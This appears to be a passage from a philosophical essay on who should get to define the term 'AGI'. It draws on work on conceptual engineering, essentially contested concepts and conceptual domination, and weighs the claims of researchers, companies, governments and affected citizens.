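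### What the word does apart from its meaning

Cappelen uses the term "lexical effects" for the effects a word has apart from its meaning and what a speaker uses it to convey. These effects are why parents care what they name a child. Chalmers gives the name of his own field as an example. He doubts that philosophers would have been as interested in "concept repair", even if the phrase had stood for much the same work, because "conceptual engineering" sounds like something larger. He says openly that he wants the more powerful name for the projects he favours.

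"AGI" has strong lexical effects. It brings to mind the machines of science fiction and has come to stand for the industry's goal. "A model that is very good at mathematics and uneven at office work" might describe Astra more accurately, but a company wouldn't use that phrase to announce a new era to reporters. A company therefore has a reason to keep the term even when its products don't fit the old definition. If it drops autonomy from the definition or leaves "generally smarter" unexplained, it can apply the term sooner and still benefit from the excitement that the more demanding definition created.

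Having this reason doesn't prove that companies act on it. Brockman may simply believe that Astra is AGI. The effect also doesn't always help a company, because the name excites investors but frightens voters. Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the name.

Lexical effects can also wear out. On Evans's account of reference, "AGI" will come to refer to whatever is the source of most of what people associate with the word. If companies apply it to one product after another, that source will increasingly be software that people use at work and find fault with. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think marketers have already used up the awe that "AI" once inspired, and a company that calls each new model AGI may do the same to the awe that "AGI" inspires.

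## Who should decide what the words mean

Someone who could fix the public meaning of "AGI" might still have no right to do so. If a definition of intelligence depends on values as well as facts, knowing how a language model works doesn't qualify anyone to write it alone. The case for leaving the definition to AI experts, as we leave the definition of a volt to specialists, is stronger if it depends only on facts.

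### Why the disagreement outlasts the evidence

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that competent people go on disagreeing about some concepts, such as art and democracy, however much evidence they share. He called these essentially contested concepts and gave seven conditions for being one. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones uses Gallie's idea to explain the dispute about AGI, but leaves open whether the term meets every condition.

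| Gallie's condition | Does "AGI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Yes, since a company that announces AGI is claiming a triumph |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as breadth, skill, learning and independence |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes, since Agüera y Arcas puts breadth first and Bach adds efficient learning |
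| The achievement can change in ways nobody foresaw | Yes, since machines turned out far more uneven than the early researchers pictured |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own against theirs | Partly |
| All sides trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides helps to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement | Unclear |

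Aguilera Briones thinks rival users recognise that the word is in dispute. Critics such as Gary Marcus certainly do, but many people who use the word assume everyone else who uses it has the same goal. They can't be defending a side in a dispute they haven't noticed.

A bigger problem is that "AGI" has no agreed exemplar. Rival churches have one, since they all claim to follow the first Christians, but researchers adopted "AGI" before anyone had built such a machine. The human mind is the nearest candidate, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it is general, and people who accept it as a model disagree about whether to compare machines with a typical adult or an expert.

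Gallie added his last two conditions to distinguish a real contest over one concept from a confusion in which people use one word for several things. If the dispute over "AGI" is only a confusion, giving each thing its own name should end most of it. If it is a real contest, people will keep arguing over who gets to use "AGI" without a qualifier. Aguilera Briones is right that better test results won't be enough to end the dispute in either case.

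Gallie's first condition resembles what philosophers now call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Courageous" is an example. Two people who agree on what a firefighter did may still disagree about whether she was courageous or reckless, because they disagree about whether the risk was worth taking. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is a thick concept too. To call a machine intelligent is to describe what it does and to say that it does it well. They think "AGI" also involves the question of which machines are worth building.

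Values can enter a definition without anyone noticing. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, they wrote that language models had achieved its "most important parts", while admitting that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. No test of a model could show that translation matters more than arithmetic. Morris and colleagues favour definitions that people can test, but that doesn't explain why they leave physical tasks out of their requirements for generality, since it is easy to test whether a robot has made coffee.

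A researcher might reply that a technical definition needn't praise anything. Morris and colleagues say they want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another, and that nobody can design a language for assessing risks without a view about which risks matter most. They also point to the car industry's levels of automation, on which Morris and colleagues modelled their own scale. The designers of those levels meant only to make communication easier, but Hopkins and Schwanen argue that the levels promote a single, expert-led vision of the future of transport.

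That criticism concerns the choice of what to put on the scale, not the engineer's judgement that a particular car belongs at a particular level. Values can shape a definition of AGI too, but once people have decided that AGI requires the ability to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, whether a robot can do it is a question of fact.

### Researchers

Researchers have a claim to define "AGI" because they know what can be measured. A legislator might want to regulate machines that "really understand", but the law would achieve little if no evaluator could identify one. Specialists already define much of the vocabulary of medicine. The World Health Organization publishes a classification of diseases and revises it regularly, so that doctors, insurers and regulators can use the same terms. Queloz and Bieber accept this kind of control because it is so important that doctors mean the same thing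 by a medical term.

Shields, in *Conceptual Domination*, similarly sees nothing wrong with molecular biologists settling among themselves what counts as cell death. But who should take part depends on the occasion as well as the concept. Scholars can argue in a journal about what a person is without consulting the public, whereas every voter is entitled to a say in a referendum on whether corporations are persons. By this reasoning, researchers can decide what "AGI" means in their own papers, but they need further authority to decide what it means in a law.

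The main difficulty is that researchers' expertise covers only part of what a definition has to settle. They can estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, for example, but they have no special authority about how much worse it would be to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar point using what philosophers of science call the argument from inductive risk. It holds that when wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim could do serious social harm, social values should influence how much evidence scientists demand. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend this argument to accepting definitions.

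A preference for what can be measured also favors large institutions, which can coordinate their work and automate decisions when they have a common measure. Less powerful groups often resist such decisions by insisting that some things can't be measured. A nurse who says that no score captures what she does for a frightened patient may be right, even if she is also protecting her job.

### Companies

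In practice, companies decide much of what the words mean. They can argue that whoever makes a new thing usually gets to name it, and that they can test a model for months before outsiders see it. A public committee might take years to agree on a definition, and by then the machines it had in mind would be out of date.

Companies gain or lose by how these words are defined, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when their contract referred to AGI. An interest in a definition doesn't make it wrong, since a scholar with nothing at stake could sincerely arrive at the same one. Shields therefore distinguishes between people who try to find the best concept and happen to reach one that favours a company, and people who don't care whether their concept is the best. Shields calls it conceptual domination when people use institutions to impose a view of a concept because it serves their interests, whatever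 an honest inquiry would conclude.

One of Shields's examples concerns multi-level marketing companies, which sell products through independent distributors who can also earn money by recruiting more distributors. US courts have found that such a company can be an illegal pyramid scheme if nobody outside its network buys the products, since most distributors could then recover their money only by recruiting others. In 2017 members of Congress introduced a bill, partly drafted by industry lobbyists, that was presented as a ban on pyramid schemes. Supporters praised the clarity of its definition, which covered plans that pay people for recruitment rather than mainly for sales to "ultimate users". But the bill counted distributors as ultimate users, so a company that sold only to its own distributors could have escaped the ban.

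Shields looks for several signs of domination, including very poor reasoning, avoiding debate with qualified critics, and using official authority to cut an inquiry short. The US Justice Department's 2002 memorandum on torture had all of these. The department wrote it behind closed doors and did not mention a case in which a court had upheld convictions for waterboarding prisoners, although a lawyer could have found it in seconds. None of them is conclusive, because some people reason badly in good faith, and clever dominators can appear open-minded.

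Greg Brockman's suggestion that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI doesn't fit this description, because he left readers to decide for themselves and nobody had to accept his view. A company would come much closer to domination if it helped write a law that placed duties on the makers of AGI and defined AGI to exclude its own products. Even then, outsiders would have trouble proving the company's motives, and Shields points out that people can be wrong about their own.

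### Auditing a definition

Aguilera Briones avoids the problem of motives by auditing the arrangements around a definition. The auditor asks who wrote the definition, who has a material interest in whether a system meets it, who certifies that it does, whether outsiders can check or appeal the result, and who may revise the wording. The auditor also records what kind of interest each party has, since a researcher's attachment to a theory is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than a contract worth billions.

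Aguilera Briones applies the audit to the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter and to the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Question | OpenAI's charter | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | A company that builds AI | A large group from many institutions, including AI companies and safety organisations |
| Who has an interest in the verdict? | The company, which may gain from declaring AGI (to raise money) or from denying it (to avoid obligations) | The authors, who want others to adopt their definition and have published positions to defend; no documented financial stake in a verdict |
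| Who certifies success? | Nobody in particular | The authors, with their own set of tests |
| Can outsiders check or appeal? | No | No formal procedure |
| Who can revise it? | The company, by an undisclosed procedure | Psychologists outside the group control the underlying theory; the authors control how to adapt it to machines |

The academic definition does better, but it also has no official outside judge. Outsiders have some protection in practice, because they can grade a model themselves and dispute the result, which the charter's vaguer wording doesn't allow. Revision also matters in OpenAI's case, because its newer description of AGI no longer mentions autonomy. With a public record of revisions, readers would have known when and why the company made this change.

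The audit can't show that a definition is bad. A company could write an excellent one, and independence doesn't guarantee that a professor's will be useful. Like the statement of interests at the end of a medical paper, the audit helps readers see where to look harder. Aguilera Briones accepts that the audit applies to its own author, who would benefit professionally if governments adopted it, but argues that this is like an instrument maker's interest in selling a meter, which is no reason to want a particular reading.

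### Public institutions

Governments have a claim to decide because definitions can have public consequences. If a law taxes the owners of AGI or limits where they may use it, the people who live under the law should be able to remove whoever wrote the definition. They can vote out a legislature but not a company's board. Public bodies can also enforce their definitions, at least in their own proceedings.

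Aguilera Briones worries about governments that give away the power to define these terms. Suppose a country regulates "general" AI by referring to a test that a foreign laboratory maintains. If the laboratory makes the test harder, some products will no longer fall under the country's rules, even though none of its legislators voted for the change. The country can do little about this if it lacks what Aguilera Briones calls definitional sovereignty, the institutional capacity to set or contest a definition, to decide whether a system meets it, and to revise it through bodies that answer to its own public.

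Few countries write the definitions that others use. An index of 19 Latin American countries found that they receive about 1.12% of the world's investment in AI, although they produce some 6.6% of the world's economic output. Aguilera Briones doesn't recommend that each country write all its own definitions. A country can adopt a foreign definition and still say publicly where it fits local needs badly, refuse particular revisions, and employ analysts who understand its assumptions. It can also join the bodies that write the standards. A poorer country could employ such analysts because doing so doesn't require chip factories.

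The investment figures show that these countries are likely to have little influence, but not that importing definitions has harmed them. Aguilera Briones cites no country that made a worse decision because it borrowed a definition of AGI. The argument is more convincing about national rankings of "AI maturity", since research on other rankings has found that institutions reorganise themselves to rank higher. A government that does this may spend money closing a gap that matters mainly to the ranking's designers.

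Shared definitions also let countries compare results and recognise one another's safety tests, and they spare small states the cost of writing their own standards. Aguilera Briones accepts these advantages and objects only to adopting a definition without being able to question it.

The main difficulty with public control is that a national authority can be captured too. A government that takes the definition from a foreign laboratory and gives it to an unaccountable ministry or a favoured domestic company changes who writes it without improving the arrangement. Aguilera Briones therefore makes domestic legitimacy part of definitional sovereignty. Several groups must have a voice, the authority must state its reasons, and people must be able to challenge it before a court or similar body. The same audit questions apply to a ministry as to a company.

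### The people affected

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom AI will affect to take part in defining it. Developers say that AGI will change almost everyone's life. If they believe this, they can hardly claim that its definition concerns only them. The argument draws on Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, who hold that when research on thick concepts such as well-being influences policy, researchers should take their values from a political process that includes the people with a stake in the research, rather than rely on their own.

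Participation can also improve a decision, because people who are left out often know something useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe community groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Women used the forests most, but some groups allowed only one member from each household, usually a man, or met when women were busy at home. According to the study they cite, excluding women made the groups less efficient as well as less fair. Excluding people from decisions about what "AGI" means could have similar effects. Office workers know which parts of their jobs look routine but aren't, and deaf people would have good reason to object to a standard for general intelligence that requires hearing.

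Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think publishing the reasons for a definition isn't enough. Their evidence comes from Ahmad Elabbar's study of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. Developed countries submit 89% of the government reviews of its summary for policymakers. Even if the panel explained every choice it made, a reader would need to know a lot about carbon accounting to see what it could have chosen instead. Readers would need similar expertise to judge the weights in a score for general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest involving elected representatives or citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue and advises the public and politicians. They still regard specialists as indispensable, and they don't want a referendum on every detail.

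The affected people are hard to identify because they may include everyone. Whoever chooses an assembly's members and writes its questions can determine much of the outcome. Shields describes a manager who holds regular meetings to hear employees' ideas and then ignores all of them, which helps to fend off a union. A company could consult the public about AGI in the same way. An assembly may also fail to agree, and a vote would then leave the minority with a definition it rejects.

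*What's Wrong With "Conceptual Amelioration"?* warns that philosophers who redesign concepts tend to overstate how much conceptual change matters, and risk neglecting the theory of justice. A citizens' assembly on what to do for people who lose their jobs to machines would probably be more useful than one on the word "AGI". If it recommended a new benefit or tax, its members would have to decide when this should begin, and they would then be working on a definition whose purpose they understood. Citizens could decide what the rule is for and which mistakes would be worse, and researchers could design the tests.

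### Imposing a meaning and arguing for one

Whoever decides what the words mean, how they get other people to go along is also a concern. Queloz and Bieber argue that the difficulty of changing a word's meaning, which philosophers usually treat as an obstacle, is often a good thing in a liberal democracy. They offer two reasons why a society should not give an authority the power to make everyone adopt new concepts quickly through schools, the press and the police.

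One danger is that the wrong people might gain the power to change what words mean. The philologist Victor Klemperer described how the Nazis changed what young Germans understood by heroism without needing an official definition. For twelve years, newspapers, broadcasts and school books applied the word more and more exclusively to soldiers. After the war, Klemperer found that students who sincerely wanted to unlearn Nazi ideas still thought of heroism this way. Even people with excellent concepts to promote should hesitate to create such a power, because they can't be sure who will hold it next.

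The other reason is that a democratic government needs the consent of the people it governs, who judge it by concepts such as legitimacy. If the government controlled those concepts, it could make its own acts count as legitimate. Similarly, if a government could make everyone use "safe AI" to mean whatever its own agency had licensed, people would have no simple way to say that the agency had licensed something unsafe.

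The problem remains even when conceptual engineers mean well. In *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, Kitsik (2022) discusses engineers who try to improve how other people reason by shaping their concepts without consulting or openly persuading them. An editor would be doing this if she quietly removed "AGI" from a newspaper because she thought the term made readers gullible. She might be right about her readers, but they would have no chance to disagree.

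Smyth, in *The New Philosopher-Kings*, argues that good results don't by themselves justify changing people's concepts. Concepts are partly made up of mental states or abilities, so changing them means changing people. Smyth compares a concept to a heart, since someone who would rather keep her own heart than accept a more efficient mechanical one isn't necessarily making a mistake. Engineers therefore have to connect their proposals to reasons that the people concerned already have. This matters more for "intelligence" than for "AGI", because many people's self-image depends on whether they think they are intelligent, while hardly anyone's depends on what counts as AGI.

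Queloz (2022) argues in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* that scientists have a reason to adopt an exact concept because they already want exactness, while other people need to see what the concept would do for them. A hospital manager has no reason to adopt François Chollet's definition of intelligence just because it comes with a formula, but she might have one if someone showed her that it predicts which system will cope with a new scanner.

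One possible reply to the worry about imposing concepts is that someone who argues openly for a meaning leaves other people free to reject it. Queloz and Bieber object to the power to enforce a concept, not to recommending one, and they note that philosophers usually announce their redefinitions and give reasons. Persuasion may also work better than enforcement. Podosky, in *Can conceptual engineering actually promote social justice?*, says that conceptual engineering can serve justice only if engineers can spread a proposal through a large community, change social categories, get people to adopt the proposal for the right reasons, and do all this without causing harm. Enforcement may not supply the right reasons. A clerk who uses an inclusive definition of "marriage" only because the law requires it may follow the rules with same-sex couples and still think no better of them.

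Power plays some part even in open argument. Queloz and Bieber admit that people give in to charisma as well as to reasons, and that children learn arithmetic partly because they have to be at school. In the debate about AGI, the leader of a large company can reach far more people than a critic can. One could therefore object that keeping meanings hard to change protects whoever already has the most influence. Queloz and Bieber consider a similar objection, about societies whose concepts are already oppressive, and reply that powerful people would be the most likely to take over any new authority over concepts. That is a good reason not to create an official body to define "AGI", and all the more reason for journalists to ask for a definition whenever a company announces AGI. Asking limits the company's influence without giving anyone else control over the word.

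### Whether anyone has to decide for everybody

Most of these problems arise because people want one authority for all purposes. Instead, each institution could define "AGI" for its own use and say so. The astronomers who voted on "planet" decided what counts as a planet in official classifications, and people who disagreed about Pluto broke no rule. Likewise, a research group could report that a system is "AGI by the ten-ability definition of 2025", while a statute could define AGI by the share of paid work that machines must be able to do. Both definitions could be used correctly without either body having authority over the other.

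This would meet Queloz and Bieber's conditions for controlling concepts in a democracy. The control should cover only a limited field, and the people who exercise it should do so openly and be accountable, for instance by facing elections. A newspaper that dislikes a court's definition of "AGI" can ignore it in its own pages, and a party to a case can appeal.

An institution's definition "for its own use" can still affect outsiders, and the more it does, the weaker the institution's claim to write it alone. AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, which help determine which models they release. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its rules, with advice from an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons for changes. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy adds a public log of changes and a goal of having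 independent reviews. Both companies are open about their definitions, but the people who would suffer if a threshold were too high have no part in applying or revising it.

Separate definitions also don't settle who may use the plain word in a headline. A company could adopt an easy definition, publish it in a technical appendix and announce "AGI" to an audience that expects something more. A regulator that already polices misleading advertising could deal with this without defining the word for everyone. It could ask whether customers were likely to misunderstand the claim, as it might with a food label that says "natural".

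Some institutions do need to share a definition. If several countries agreed to inspect any AGI before its release, a developer could avoid inspection by moving to whichever country had the narrowest definition. The countries would have to negotiate a common threshold and a procedure for revising it, and each would need its own experts to judge whether a proposed revision was in its interest. But the definition would have to apply only within the agreement, and their researchers and newspapers could still use the word in other ways.
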